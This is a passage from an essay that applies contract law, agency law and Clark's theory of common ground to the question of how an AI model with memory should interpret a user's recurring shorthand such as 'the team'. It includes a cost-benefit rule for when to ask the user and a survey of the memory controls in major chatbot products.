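The Restatement also limits what conduct can prove. In one of its illustrations, several railroads agree to split the costs of another line on a "wheelage basis". For years they pay in proportion to the shares they own in it, until all but one decide that this was a mistake. According to the commentary in Open Casebook, the payments don't support reading "wheelage" that way, because share ownership is plainly unrelated to any possible meaning of the word. The share dealers' use of "buy" was just as far from its dictionary meaning, but both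 of them understood the word in that sense. The railroads had merely paid in a way that did not fit the word, which looks more like an error than a private meaning.

### When past usage and express words conflict

The Code's two rules are hard to apply together. If a court first uses the eleven sends to interpret "the team" as the three designers, the express term is certain to agree with the history, because the court used the history to interpret it. The rule that express terms prevail would then never affect the result. If the court instead starts with the ordinary meaning of "the team", which is all nine people, every private meaning would conflict with the express term and be overridden, and the rule that a course of dealing can give words a particular meaning would have no effect.

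Each rule applies to some cases if a conflict means that the words, read in context, cannot reasonably carry the past meaning. The Restatement takes this approach to final written agreements. According to the commentary in Open Casebook's *Parol evidence rule*, a court often cannot tell from the writing alone whether an earlier agreement contradicts it, so the court must first put the writing in context. The language must then be able to reasonably carry the meaning a party claims.

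In one illustration of what falls outside the limit, a bank customarily lends only against adequate collateral and promises a company's main shareholder that it will follow this custom. The shareholder then signs a final written guarantee of future loans "with or without security". The guarantee overrides the promise because no reasonable reading of those words requires the bank to take collateral.

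Under this test, "Send it to the team" does not conflict with the history. Three designers can be a team, and nothing else in the sentence rules out that meaning. Since the words and the history can be read together, subsection (e) requires that reading, and the file goes to the three designers.

The result is different if the user writes "Send it to the team, all nine." The file then goes to all nine, because to preserve the private meaning the assistant would have to read "nine" as "three" or ignore the last two words. Numbers can have special meanings, and Farnsworth cites an English case of 1832 in which a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200 by custom, but nothing in the eleven sessions gave "nine" an unusual meaning. The Restatement also gives exact terms more weight than general language, because people tend to pay closer attention when they are being exact.

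The difficult requests fall between these. If the user writes "send it to the whole team", she could mean all three designers or all nine members of the department, so the phrase does not displace the private meaning if the test is applied strictly. But she made eleven requests without the word "whole", and courts assume that people put words into an agreement for a reason. Whether one extra adjective negates a settled meaning is a matter of judgement. The Code's ranking does not help, because applying it requires first deciding whether a conflict exists.

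Courts have found this hard too. Farnsworth thought the law fairly clear when a party uses history only to interpret a word, since the drafters admit such evidence unless the writing carefully negates it. Disputes arise when a party wants the history to supplement or qualify the terms. In one New York case, an oil company's agreement with a service station allowed either side to end it on 90 days' notice. The operator offered evidence that companies in the trade customarily renewed unless the station had broken its agreement. The court refused to hear this evidence because the written clause covered termination completely.

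A federal appeals court was more receptive to a buyer of phosphate who had agreed to take at least 31,000 tons a year. When prices fell, the buyer ordered less and offered evidence that the fertiliser trade treats such figures as projections. The contract did not mention what should happen in a falling market, so the court found the evidence consistent with its terms. Farnsworth observed that both courts tested whether the evidence was consistent with the contract, but applied the test differently. A later federal court, in a decision noted by the Hawaii State Legislature, likewise found that a custom of protecting buyers against price rises could be consistent with a contract for the seller's posted price at delivery.

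The phosphate decision shows how far a private practice can change the effect of plain words, since almost any instruction leaves its exceptions unstated. Suppose the assistant had always left one member of the department, a freelancer, off messages about personnel, and the user had accepted this. "All nine" does not mention the freelancer, so on the appeals court's reasoning the assistant might treat the old practice as an unstated exception and send the plan to eight people, even though the user had counted nine. To give effect to its user's words, an assistant should follow the New York court here, because an old habit is a poor reason to change a number she took the trouble to give.

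### Reliance and the duty to signal a change

On the second view, once a user and an assistant have settled a meaning, both may rely on it, and the user must signal any departure. She can write "the team" without listing names, and the assistant can send a file to the three designers without asking each time. If she wants someone else to receive it, she has to give some sign, such as a number, a list of names or "the new team".

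The sign need not be a formal definition. In another Restatement illustration, a restaurant's lease requires the tenant to pay for "gas or fuel" used in cooking, and local restaurants count electricity as fuel. The parties would normally take that usage for granted. But if the lease also requires the tenant to pay for electricity only when installing a new electric range with its own meter, that clause shows that they did not adopt the usage. Similarly, if a user's designers all report directly to her, a request to "send the plan to the team and ask their line managers to reply" may show that by "the team" she means more than the designers.

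This arrangement suits the way people work. The user learned her shorthand by using it, and an assistant that followed it one day and not the next would be harder to work with than one that had never learned it. The duty to signal also offers some of the predictability of the newcomer rule, at least while she remembers how she has used the phrase.

Contract law is not quite so strict. Under the Restatement's commentary, in Open Casebook, parties may change a pattern set by their own course of dealing. Their meaning is then ordinarily a question of fact, and "no penalty is attached" if they don't follow their earlier usage. But if one party departs from a settled meaning without warning, the other may reasonably misunderstand, and section 201 may then hold the silent party to the old meaning. For the user, the equivalent risk is that the designers get the plan and the other six do not.

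A more serious objection is that she may not know she is departing from anything. A duty to announce changes works only if both sides agree on what the old meaning was. If she meant "the team" as a description and the assistant took it as a label, she sees nothing to announce after her promotion, and the assistant keeps using the label as before.

The rule also errs on the safe side here only by luck. Suppose the user had led the department for a year and had always used "the team" to mean all nine people in it. Her employer then puts her in a confidential group of three to plan redundancies, and she writes "send the redundancy list to the team". On a strict version of the second view, the assistant sends the list to the whole department, because nothing she wrote negates the settled meaning. A defender could reply that the subject of the file is itself a sign that she means something else.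 That is surely right, but a new job, an unusual recipient or a change in the time of day can be such a sign too. As the assistant takes more of these signs into account, the settled meaning governs less.

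## The view that history is only evidence of what the user wants now

On the third view, the assistant has to work out what the user means by "the team" today. The evidence includes the eleven sends, her promotion, the subject of the file and whatever she wrote this morning, and none of these automatically counts for more than the others. The assistant may still send the plan to the three designers, as it would on the second view, but only because that is probably what she wants.

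The best legal support for this view comes from agency law, which governs people who carry out someone else's instructions. A buyer and a seller each have a claim to their own reading of a contract, but an agent has no such claim because the business belongs to the principal.

### How agents must read instructions

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. This Restatement, like the one on contracts, summarises rules that American judges have developed. Software is not a legal person, so the rules apply to an assistant only by analogy. But the analogy is closer than the one with contracts, because human agents, like an assistant, have to act on an instruction when they get it, using what they know about the person who gave it.

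Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, covers how an agent should interpret a principal's instructions. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, a reasonable reading has to follow that meaning. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instruction in context. That context includes circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit.

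The first part of this rule leaves more room for private meanings than Holmes or Lord Hoffmann did. If a user explains once that "the jury" means her designers, the assistant knows what she means by it before any habit has built up. The meaning need not be unconventional either. A shipowner who tells his agent that "after 12 months" means "on the expiry of 12 months" has chosen between two ordinary senses of "after". Lord Hoffmann would not have called that a private dictionary, but the agent must still follow the shipowner's choice.

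The eleven sends are harder to fit under the first part. The assistant knows who received the files and that the user did not object, but it doesn't know whether she meant the phrase as a label or a description. The sends therefore fall under the second part of the rule, as circumstances that a reasonable person would consider along with her promotion.

A definition the user dictated would fall under the first part, at least on the day she dictated it. But section 2.02 requires the agent's understanding to be reasonable "when the agent determines how to act". A note from March records what she meant then. In October it is still excellent evidence of what she means if nothing relevant has changed, but it is weaker evidence if she has since taken over a department.

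Under Section 2.02, an agent may also take steps that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In Open Casebook's example, someone who has agreed to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

An agent's knowledge of the objective can also narrow an instruction. Open Casebook includes a problem from the Restatement about a photographer who authorises his business manager to endorse and deposit publishers' cheques. From what he has told her, she believes she may not commit him to anything else. Then a magazine sends a cheque with a notice printed on the back saying that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. Her instruction literally covers this cheque, and she has presumably endorsed many others. But she knows he did not mean her to give up his legal claims,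 so on the wording of section 2.02 she has no authority to endorse it. An assistant would be in the same position if a user who writes "send the team everything in this folder" every Friday wrote it in a week when the folder contained a spreadsheet of salaries.

Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of this Restatement, later explained the idea behind it in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015). She describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries are substitutes who use their own judgement about what is best for the person they serve. An agent must interpret instructions "in light of the principal's present wishes", and the principal can give new instructions at any time.

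On this view, the assistant is much like the servant of Holmes's despot, who uses every available means to find out what his master wants. The assistant may think that nine people ought to see a plan that affects their jobs, or that none of them should see it until it is finished, but those opinions matter only so far as they help it predict what the user would say if asked.

### A client who said "do what you want"

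In 2008, a Delaware court had to decide how to read a vague instruction in light of twenty years of dealings. Gila Dweck and Alberto Nasser were shareholders in Kids International. Nasser, who controlled the company, had dismissed Dweck as president after he discovered that she was allegedly running competing businesses from its offices. She sued, and he made claims of his own. Amnon Shiboleth, who had been Nasser's friend and main lawyer for over twenty years, handled the settlement talks, although another lawyer, Kurt Heyman, formally represented Nasser in the case.

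On 19 November 2007 Shiboleth told Dweck's side that the case was settled and that Nasser would sign. Nine days later Nasser objected to several terms and denied that Shiboleth had authority to agree to them. He said he had always meant to review the agreement himself.

In *Dweck v. Nasser*, Shiboleth testified that Nasser had told him "do what you want or what you understand". Shiboleth had settled many cases for Nasser, who gave instructions in these words each time, and both men understood them to mean that he should settle on terms he knew Nasser would accept. "That's the way we communicate for twenty years," he said. A stranger might have taken the words as indifference, or as permission to keep talking. Vice Chancellor Lamb accepted Shiboleth's account and enforced the settlement. He found that the two men's dealings over those years, together with Nasser's conduct during the talks,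 gave Shiboleth at least implied authority, which is authority that an agent reasonably believes he has because of what the principal has done.

An agent can gain implied authority through the principal's acquiescence. The principal must know what the agent has been doing, but Lamb quoted a rule that a court may infer both the knowledge and the acquiescence if the course of dealing has gone on long enough. Two decades of settled lawsuits easily meet that standard, since a client would almost certainly notice that his cases had ended. Eleven emails in a few weeks probably do not, unless the assistant showed the user who was receiving them.

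There was much other evidence besides the history. Heyman testified that Nasser had told Shiboleth to "get it done", and Nasser himself admitted saying that Shiboleth could talk in his name. Lamb had already found that Nasser expressly authorised the settlement, so the outcome would have been the same without the twenty-year history. Also, Shiboleth, whose authority was in dispute, was the one who explained what "do what you want" meant. Lamb believed him partly because Shiboleth was still close to Nasser and had every reason to protect him. An assistant's notes on what its user meant don't have that kind of support.

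The decision is compatible with the third view, although it held Nasser to what his words had meant in the past. The court asked what Shiboleth could reasonably believe on 19 November, and Nasser did not object until the 28th. If he had telephoned on the morning of the 19th and asked to see the final text first, Shiboleth could not have answered that "do what you want" had always meant something else.

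### Why past usage does not bind the user

Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's text, a principal can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, whatever the two had agreed beforehand, and the withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. The agent must also follow the principal's lawful instructions. So even if a user had promised her assistant that "the team" would always mean Ana, Ben and Chloe, she could drop that meaning without the assistant's consent.

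Principals can usually revoke the powers they grant because those powers exist for the principal's benefit. The main exceptions are powers that protect somebody else, such as a lender's power over the borrower's property, which lasts until the debt is paid. An assistant has no interest like the lender's in what "team" means.

Authority can also end without a word from the principal, which matters more for the user with the reorganisation plan. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would no longer assent, so the agent is responsible for noticing the change. The second view required the user to signal a change of meaning, which was a poor rule for her because she had not noticed that her phrase was now ambiguous.

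Sections 3.09 and 3.10 are about authority to act, not the meaning of words. But the assistant's authority here depends on what "the team" means, since it may send the plan to six more people only if the phrase includes them.

Her promotion may not meet the test in section 3.09, because it raises a doubt about the old meaning without showing that she has abandoned it. The second view has trouble with doubts like this, because on that view a settled meaning either still governs or has been displaced. If history is only evidence, a doubt can reduce its weight without removing it. In "Send it to the whole team," the word "whole" is modest evidence that she means all nine, and it is stronger evidence after a promotion than before one. The assistant can weigh it against the history without deciding whether one adjective negates a course of dealing.

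Outsiders are in a different position from the assistant. Suppose the assistant has ordered lunch from the same caterer every week for a year, on the user's account. The user tells it to stop, but through some fault it places one more order. If the caterer has not heard about the change, it may be able to hold her to that order, because an agent's apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe in it. Lamb thought Nasser was probably bound on this ground as well, because Nasser had told Dweck's husband and brothers that he would sign whatever his lawyers told him to sign. DeMott points out that consent a principal gives in advance can bind her to a transaction even if she no longer wants it.

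The third view gives up much of the predictability of the other two, because a capable model can read almost anything as a sign that the user's intention has changed. If the assistant sets aside a year of consistent usage because the user wrote at an unusual hour, it is no longer acting as an extension of the user. This objection is serious if the assistant must always act on its best guess, but less so if it can check with the user when its guess is weak.

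### When to ask

The test in Section 2.02 is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would do. Although the section does not mention asking the principal questions, a reasonable person who could reach the principal in ten seconds would ask who should read a confidential plan rather than guess.

OpenAI gives its models similar advice in the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The version dated 27 October 2025 lists misunderstanding the task as one way an assistant might pursue the wrong objective (OpenAI, 2025). In its example, a user writes "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should work out which of its actions would go wrong if it had misjudged what the user wants, and ask the user questions "as appropriate".

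Under that wording, the model should consider the action it is about to take as well as the meaning of the phrase. An assistant that is unsure who "the team" includes can safely guess when sending a lunch invitation, though it would be reckless to do so with a reorganisation plan. But "as appropriate" doesn't specify how uncertain the assistant should be, and how high the stakes should be, before it asks.

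Simple arithmetic can help. Suppose that the remembered meaning is right with probability *p*, that acting on it wrongly would cost *L*, and that a question costs *c* in time and annoyance. (How to estimate *p* from past use is a separate problem.) If the assistant acts without asking, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks, and the answer removes all doubt, the cost is just *c*. So it should ask when

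(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a different user has run a department for a year and has always used "the team" for all nine people in it. Three of them have lately been helping her with a confidential plan, so there is some chance that she now means only those three. For illustration, let *p* be 0.9 and *c* be 1. If she writes "invite the team to lunch" and the assistant wrongly invites all nine, the result is a bigger bill and some mild embarrassment, so let *L* be 3. The expected loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which is less than 1, so the assistant should send the invitation. If she writes "send the reorganisation plan to the team", a mistake would do far more harm, so let *L* be 500. The expected loss is now 50, so the assistant should ask, even though it is as confident about the phrase as before.

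For the newly promoted user, the remembered meaning is the narrow one. If the assistant follows its memory and is wrong, six people get the plan late, which might be a loss of 5. The loss of 500 arises only if the assistant wrongly abandons the remembered meaning. It has three options to compare, and their expected losses depend on how likely she is to mean the three designers.

| Probability that she means the three | Send to three | Send to all nine | Ask | Cheapest |
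|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 450 | 1 | Send to three |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 350 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 50 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1 | Send to all nine |

On these figures, the assistant should send the plan to the three designers if it is more than 80 per cent sure that she means them. It should send the plan to all nine without asking only if the chance that she means the three is below 0.2 per cent. It should ask if the chance is anywhere in between. These thresholds favour the old habit considerably, but only because a late copy does so little harm.

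The table leaves out a useful option. The three designers are on the team whichever meaning the user has in mind, so the assistant can send them the plan at once and ask only about the other six. This helps most when asking first has a serious downside. If the user is asleep and the plan has to go out before eight in the morning, the harm from waiting for her answer may be far greater than 1. Sending the plan to the designers lets work begin without the irreversible step of sending it to the other six.

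The formula assumes that her answer settles the matter, but people answer in a hurry and may approve whatever they see. Suppose that after asking, the assistant reaches the right meaning with probability *r*. The expected loss from asking is then *c* + (1 − *r*) × *L*, and asking is worthwhile only when (*r* − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. For the wide meaning, with *p* at 0.9 and *L* at 500, it is still worth asking a fairly careful user with *r* at 0.95, because 0.05 × 500 is 25, which is greater than *c*. But if she clicks "yes" without reading, her answer only repeats the assistant's guess, so *r* equals *p* and asking gains nothing, however large *L* is.

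### Whether the questions defeat the purpose of memory

One objection is that people turn memory on so they can stop explaining themselves. A user who has to say what she means by "the team" every time might as well have an assistant without memory.

Part of the answer is that a better memory leads to fewer questions. The assistant should ask only when *L* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 − *p*). With no history, *p* might be 0.5, and the assistant should ask whenever a mistake would be more than twice as bad as a question. It would therefore ask about the lunch invitation, where *L* is 3. At *p* = 0.9 a mistake has to be more than ten times as bad as a question, and at 0.99 more than a hundred times. This spares the user most of the trivial questions and leaves those about things like the reorganisation plan, where she would probably rather be interrupted.

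The assistant can also make its question easier to answer by proposing the names. "Who do you mean by 'the team'?" makes her recall the names and type them, while "Send to Ana, Ben and Chloe?" takes a glance and a keystroke. If answering the first takes 1 unit of effort, answering the second might take 0.2. For the redundancy list or the plan, the assistant should wait for her reply. For a lunch invitation, it can show the names and send the message after a few seconds unless she stops it, which takes her almost no effort.

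Even quick checks can add up. If the burden of a confirmation counts as 0.2, the formula justifies one even for lunch, where the expected loss was 0.3. Twenty confirmations a week then add up to 4, twice the burden of two open questions about the messages that mattered. A user who sees twenty is also likely to stop reading them, so they won't protect her when the plan comes along. An assistant should therefore keep checks that need an answer for serious cases, even if each one seems worthwhile on its own.

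The wording of such a check can help the user answer it well. If it lists only three familiar names, she may approve them without thinking about who is missing. "Send to Ana, Ben and Chloe, and not to the other six in your department?" takes a second longer to read but shows her the choice she is making. If she approves the names, the assistant also has evidence for next time that she knew who would receive the file.

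## Whether a stored memory is shared by both sides

When a user approves a list of names before a file goes out, she and the assistant have both seen who will receive it. A stored memory is less clearly shared. The system can save "User's team: Ana, Ben and Chloe, designers" without telling her, and she may never open the settings page where the line appears. A course of dealing has to give the parties a common basis for interpreting each other's words, so a file that only one side consults can hardly establish a private meaning.

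### The legal conditions and the eleven sends

In the New York State Senate's text, section 1-303 lists knowledge, an opportunity to object and acceptance only for a course of performance. These conditions are a sensible test of the eleven sends too, since two parties can hardly have a "common" understanding of dealings that one of them knew nothing about.

The history must consist of conduct between the parties. The eleven requests and the eleven emails qualify because the user asked and the assistant acted, but the note does not, because the system wrote it alone. Many users seem to leave writing such notes entirely to the system, since Dash detected explicit memory requests from only 25 of the 80 people studied. In Westhäußer and colleagues' research system, saving one memory also updates the five most closely related ones, so a conversation about something else could change an entry about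 the team, or at least its links. Such a note resembles a trader's private ledger, which may record the dealings accurately but which the other trader had no part in writing.

The user must also know the nature of the performance, which here means who received the files. If she had no way to see the names, she hasn't acquiesced, however many files the assistant sent. The case is harder if the assistant replied "Done" but left copies in her sent-mail folder. She could have found out who received the files, but the statute requires actual knowledge, so copies she never opened probably don't count.

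If the user sees the list of recipients only after an email has been sent, she can still object, but only in time to change the next one. With eleven separate sends, she had eleven chances to object. If the assistant had sent all eleven files overnight and shown her a single log in the morning, she would have had one chance, and it would be misleading to count her silence as eleven acceptances.

The user can accept without saying anything. According to a Restatement comment in *Contract Formation*, offer and acceptance matter less once one party has performed repeatedly while the other knew the nature of the performance and could object. If the user saw the names every time, her silence counts as acceptance. But her team had only three people at the time, so her silence cannot show that she wanted "the team" to exclude people who joined later.

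### What repetition alone can do

In *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991), Judge John M. Wisdom, writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether one side can create a course of dealing by repeatedly sending the same form. Step-Saver assembled computer systems for doctors' and lawyers' offices. Between August 1986 and March 1987 it bought 142 copies of a program called Multilink Advanced from The Software Link (TSL), usually about twenty at a time. It ordered by telephone and then sent a purchase order, and TSL shipped the copies with an invoice. Nobody mentioned a disclaimer of warranties in the calls or the paperwork. But each package carried a printed licence that disclaimed every warranty except one against defective disks and stated that opening the package meant accepting its terms.

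Customers began to complain almost as soon as Step-Saver installed the systems, and at least twelve sued. Step-Saver then sued TSL and the terminal maker, Wyse. The trial judge held that the licence was the complete agreement between Step-Saver and TSL. On appeal, TSL argued that even if one licence would not have bound Step-Saver, repeated use of the licence had made its terms part of the agreement.

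Wisdom rejected the argument. A course of dealing ordinarily depends on what the parties have done about a particular issue. He wrote that if a supplier of paving material twice gives a contractor price protection, a jury may infer that price protection is part of their agreement. Step-Saver and TSL had never had a serious dispute before, so neither had done anything about warranties, except that TSL had kept sending the form.

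He gave two reasons why this was not enough. First, Step-Saver knew from the forms what terms TSL wanted, but TSL shipped the program without first getting Step-Saver's express assent, so Step-Saver could reasonably believe that the two companies were doing business on the terms they had discussed. Second, a seller who deals with the same buyer many times has many chances to negotiate, so if it still has no signed agreement, its terms are probably not part of the bargain. TSL had twice asked Step-Saver to sign agreements with similar disclaimers. Step-Saver refused, and TSL kept selling to it.

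The holding applies only to terms in a form that section 2-207 of the Code would otherwise keep out of the contract. That section governs forms that add to or differ from what the parties agreed. Wisdom acknowledged that one court had decided the other way, though most had not.

A note in an assistant's memory is weaker evidence of a shared meaning than TSL's licence, because the licence was printed on every package Step-Saver received, while the user may never have seen the note. Suppose the assistant emailed the user a weekly summary that included the line "The team: Ana, Ben and Chloe", and she ignored eleven of these without ever asking it to send anything to the team. On Wisdom's reasoning, she would learn from the summaries how the assistant reads the phrase, but they would not show that she had agreed. Eleven messages that she could see the assistant sending to the team are more like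 the paving supplier's price protection, because the assistant acted on its reading of who belongs to the team and she did not object.

### Common ground

The law's "common basis of understanding" closely resembles what psychologists call common ground, which is what two parties both know and each knows the other knows. Herbert Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of his book on language use, shows how two people can agree about something without its being common ground. In his example, he and his son each believe they share the knowledge that he will be home at six. Clark believes it because of a note he left, which his son has not read. His son believes it because of a different note, which never reached Clark. Each is right that the other knows, but only by luck, because neither has good grounds for thinking so.

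What they lack is a single basis that both have seen. Clark's definition, which he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, says that a proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b* such that:

1. everyone in the group has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to all of them that everyone has this information;
3. *b* indicates to all of them that *p*.

Other theorists had defined common ground as an endless series: I know *p*, I know that you know *p*, I know that you know that I know *p*, and so on. Clark points out that no mind could hold all these statements. Two people looking at the same shell on a beach, each aware that the other is looking, can have common ground without them. Clark also uses "has information" broadly, to cover knowing, believing and seeing, so the phrase can apply to an assistant without settling whether a language model believes anything.

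If the assistant lists the recipients in the chat, the list can serve as *b*. Both sides have the conversation it appears in, each can tell that the other has it, and it indicates that the file went to Ana, Ben and Chloe. A note that the user has never seen can't serve as *b*, because she doesn't have it. Even if she opens her settings, reads the note and leaves it unchanged, the assistant may have no sign that she has read it, and she cannot tell whether the system will retrieve it for her next request. They would then have the same information without having it in common.

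Clark writes that a father and son who look at a conch shell together have excellent evidence that it is there but poor evidence that it is six years old. Similarly, the visible lists are excellent evidence of who received the files but much poorer evidence of what "the team" meant.

Clark also describes two people who are wrong about what they share. He takes the shell for a snail shell and assumes his son does too, while his son assumes they both take it for a conch. Neither notices until he mentions "the snail shell" and his son asks, "What snail shell?" A user and an assistant can make the same mistake when they differ over whether "the team" is a label or a description. If the assistant sends the plan without showing the user the names, she has no cue to ask whom it meant by "the team".

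According to Clark, people have some common ground from belonging to the same community and some from having had experiences together. This is roughly the difference between usage of trade and course of dealing. The second kind, personal common ground, needs something like a diary, whose entries record the diarist, the other person and what they experienced together. Couples build private vocabularies from such experiences. In one study Clark cites, "Let's go for a bike ride" was an invitation to smoke marijuana. The stored line "User's team: Ana, Ben and Chloe, designers" is closer to an encyclopedia entry, because it gives a fact about the user but doesn't record an occasion when she and the assistant settled it. A search that returns the original exchanges is closer to a diary.

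One person can know a great deal about another without the two sharing that knowledge. Clark imagines a spy, Connie, who learns as much about Ann as Ann's friend Ben knows. Connie is still a stranger to Ann, because they have no history together. An assistant with a detailed profile that its user has never seen is in much the same position.

Connie might still be good at predicting what Ann means. So if history is only evidence, an unshared memory is still useful, though less so than a shared one, because the user has had no chance to correct it. The lack of sharing is a bigger problem for the view that an established private meaning governs. Under that view, the user has to signal when she departs from a settled meaning, which is unfair if she never knew that the assistant had settled on one.

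### How people confirm that they have understood

People add to their common ground through what Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. One person says something and the other gives evidence of having understood it. In a recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he answers "yeah", and she says "no". They don't both have reason to think she understood his question until she says "no". The speaker and listener aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, rather than perfectly.

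The absence of an objection is weak evidence that both sides share a stored memory. Clark and Brennan argue that if speakers looked only for signs of trouble, they would often accept things they had little reason to believe. A listener who misunderstands without realising it gives no sign. People therefore look for positive evidence of understanding, usually an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a reply that fits, or continued attention.

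An assistant asked to send a file could acknowledge the request with "Done" whether it sent the file to three people or nine. The reply "Sent to Ana, Ben and Chloe" shows how it interpreted the request. Similarly, a speaker in one of Clark and Brennan's examples repeats part of a book's identification number back to the person who gave it. If the user answers the assistant with "Thanks, ask Chloe for comments by Friday", her reply fits what the assistant told her, which is some evidence that she read the names and accepted them. An overnight task provides less evidence, because the user may not be paying attention.

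The legal test is more lenient than the standard in ordinary conversation, since it treats silence as acceptance once the other party knows what is being done and has a chance to object. That makes sense between merchants, who can protect themselves by reading their paperwork. A user who skims a confirmation has done little to show she agrees with it, so an assistant should give more weight to a reply that uses the names than to no reply.

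How much confirmation people want also depends on what they are doing. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of two people arranging to meet at a restaurant. If one will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters whether the other is on time, they need less evidence that the message got through. People also try to keep their joint effort low, so a speaker who is unsure of a description may offer it in a questioning tone and let the listener confirm it, as an assistant does when it proposes the names.

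### What users can see and what they know

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users inspect and change at least some of what they remember. ChatGPT provides a memory summary that users can correct. OpenAI says this summary is high-level and may leave out less relevant details, as well as details from sources it does not display individually. ChatGPT could therefore use a remembered meaning of "the team" that does not appear in the summary. Where available, users can switch to the older system, which keeps a list of individual memories.

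Claude lists all its memories by topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each one, or ask Claude in a chat to change it. If a user has allowed Claude to remember sensitive subjects such as health, a notice appears each time it saves something about them. Anthropic describes no such notice for ordinary subjects, so a user would probably have to look through the list to learn that Claude had recorded who is on her team.

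Gemini users can find, edit and delete information they have asked it to save, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Gemini can also learn from past chats. Google introduced this feature with the setting on by default, according to its *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. Users can switch it off and delete their past chats.

The three products also give some sign that memory has shaped an answer. ChatGPT may show "Sources" below a response, such as a past chat, a saved memory or a connected email, but OpenAI warns that these "may not show every factor" behind it. Claude links to the original chats when it refers to previous conversations, though Anthropic describes no similar link for answers that draw on a stored topic. Gemini can display "Your saved info" or, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini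 Apps*, "Previous chats", but Google warns that either label may be wrong.

Such labels are useful, but the user can't see from them how the assistant interpreted her words. If "I've sent the plan to the team" appeared with the label "Previous chats" below it, she still wouldn't know who had received the plan. If the assistant named the recipients instead, she could see the interpretation even without learning that it came from memory.

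An assistant can use a memory openly without announcing it. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions distinguished between a system that uses what it remembers and one that announces that it remembers. One described a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene. The user could recognise the gesture because it appeared in the story, whereas a user who sees only "Done" has nothing comparable to recognise.

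Controls also do little for people who don't know that the assistant has a memory. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought memory lasted only for a single conversation, and some thought their chats became part of the model's training data. Others had a rough idea that the system summarised or selected what to keep. One was unsure whether a memory function existed, and an AI researcher in the group had never used it. The sample is too small and too young to show how common these beliefs are, and products have changed since.

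Zhang and colleagues report that believing memory ends with the conversation led users to start new chats to "reset" a model stuck on a flawed instruction. A user who did this would think she had also cleared any special meaning of "the team", but the assistant might carry that meaning into the new chat. Her silence about it could not count as acquiescence, because she would not know that the earlier sessions still had any effect.

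### Who the parties are

Even a history that everyone could see counts as a course of dealing only if it is between the same parties. Suppose the user's deputy made five of the eleven requests from her account. The system may have recorded all eleven as coming from one user, but the deputy's silence about the recipients is not hers. If he was working on her behalf, it may be reasonable to hold her to the practice, as a company is held to its clerks' dealings with a supplier. If he was sending his own files, only the other six requests are part of her history.

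A memory shared across a workplace raises the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic keeps memories on its business plans separate for each member, and states that an organisation's owners cannot view or edit them. If another product pooled them, an entry about Ana, Ben and Chloe could affect a finance manager who had never met the designers and had five people of her own. Pooled memory is better suited to usages of trade. If everyone in the office calls the Thursday budget review "the clinic", a newcomer can reasonably expect an assistant to know this. But one manager's way of referring to the designers does not become an office usage just because colleagues' assistants can read about it.

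Other people can also remove an assistant's side of the history. If an organisation's owner turns off Claude's memory, the system immediately deletes every member's entries. A parent can manage some of ChatGPT's memory controls on a linked teenager's account. On work and school Google accounts, administrators control the settings for Gemini activity, and users may not be able to see how long Google keeps their chats. A trader who loses his records still took part in the dealings and may remember them. After a deletion, the user still remembers her shorthand, but the assistant may have no record left of what it means. If nobody tells her, she will keep writing "the team" as though its meaning were still shared.

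Replacing the model is less clearly a change of party. A company that hires a new sales clerk is still the same company, and its customers can expect it to honour what the old clerk did. The user deals with a service that keeps its name and her account from one model to the next. But the new model has to work from notes, and it may interpret them differently. The old model might have treated "User's team: Ana, Ben and Chloe" as a label, while the new one treats it as a description that the promotion has made out of date, and the user would see no reason to explain herself again.

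Like the model, the memory system can change. When Anthropic moved users to Claude's current memory, it told anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something that they could export the old memory until 9 September 2026 and paste the missing part back in. This helps a user who knows what the old memory contained, but a user who had never seen an entry about her team would not know it was missing.

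## How many uses establish a private meaning

If a user asks an assistant to send a file to "the team" and it shows her that it sent the file to Ana, Ben and Chloe, she can see how it interpreted the phrase. She may say nothing because she agrees, or because the mistake is too small to mention. After eleven files without an objection, it is much less likely that she disagrees. Contract law doesn't set the number of occasions needed to establish a meaning, but one is not enough. Experiments with people give some rough figures, and a short calculation shows how much each extra occasion adds.

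### Why one occasion is not enough

The Code defines a course of dealing as a sequence of conduct, so a single earlier transaction cannot be one. The drafters' comment on course of performance, published by the Hawaii State Legislature, likewise excludes "a single occasion of conduct". The drafters add that one occasion can still affect the parties' rights under other sections, such as those on a buyer who accepts goods without specifying their defects.

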